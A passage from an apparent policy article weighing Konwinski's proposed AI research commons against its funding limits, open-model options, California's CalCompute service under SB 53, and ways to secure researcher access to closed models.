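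The shared research centre that Konwinski proposes, which he calls a research commons, would be much larger than a national model project. It would need money, computing power on the scale that frontier developers use, access to the best models, leading scientists from many institutions, staff to run it, and companies willing to contribute to something they did not control. The commons could keep a dangerous result private, since Konwinski is not asking for "openness at all costs".

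Money is the obvious obstacle. A commons with $1 billion a year would be rich by academic standards, but Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every nine days in the third quarter of 2026. Konwinski hopes, without offering evidence, that having less money would push the commons' scientists towards new model designs, safety techniques and tests that the companies overlook. But plenty of useful research needs a capable model, not the most capable one, and the cost of matching older models falls quickly, as the estimate of under $10 million for rebuilding a 2023 model suggests.

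If the commons had to choose, another set of downloadable weights would probably be a poor use of its money, since Chinese companies and Meta already publish stronger ones than it could afford to make. Those companies rarely publish their data and methods, so a somewhat weaker model released with everything needed to rebuild it would let scientists study how training produces particular abilities and faults. App makers would gain less, because most want the best answers for the price and have little use for training data.

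CalCompute, a public computing service proposed in SB 53, is the closest thing in the new laws to Konwinski's commons. A group of 14 academics, union representatives, public advocates and technical experts would design it. Their plan would cover a state-owned cloud platform, people to run it, and a process for deciding who can use it. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and the group's report is due by 1 January 2027. CalCompute would help scientists and small companies run open models that are too big for their own computers, but the law does not guarantee them access to closed models.

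The commons would also need that access, and only the companies can give it. If they gave it voluntarily, they could also withdraw it, so the commons would still be working at the permissioned frontier that Konwinski wants to escape. A legislature could instead require access on the terms Illinois has set for auditors, with scientists running experiments on the company's computers and taking away the results but not the weights.
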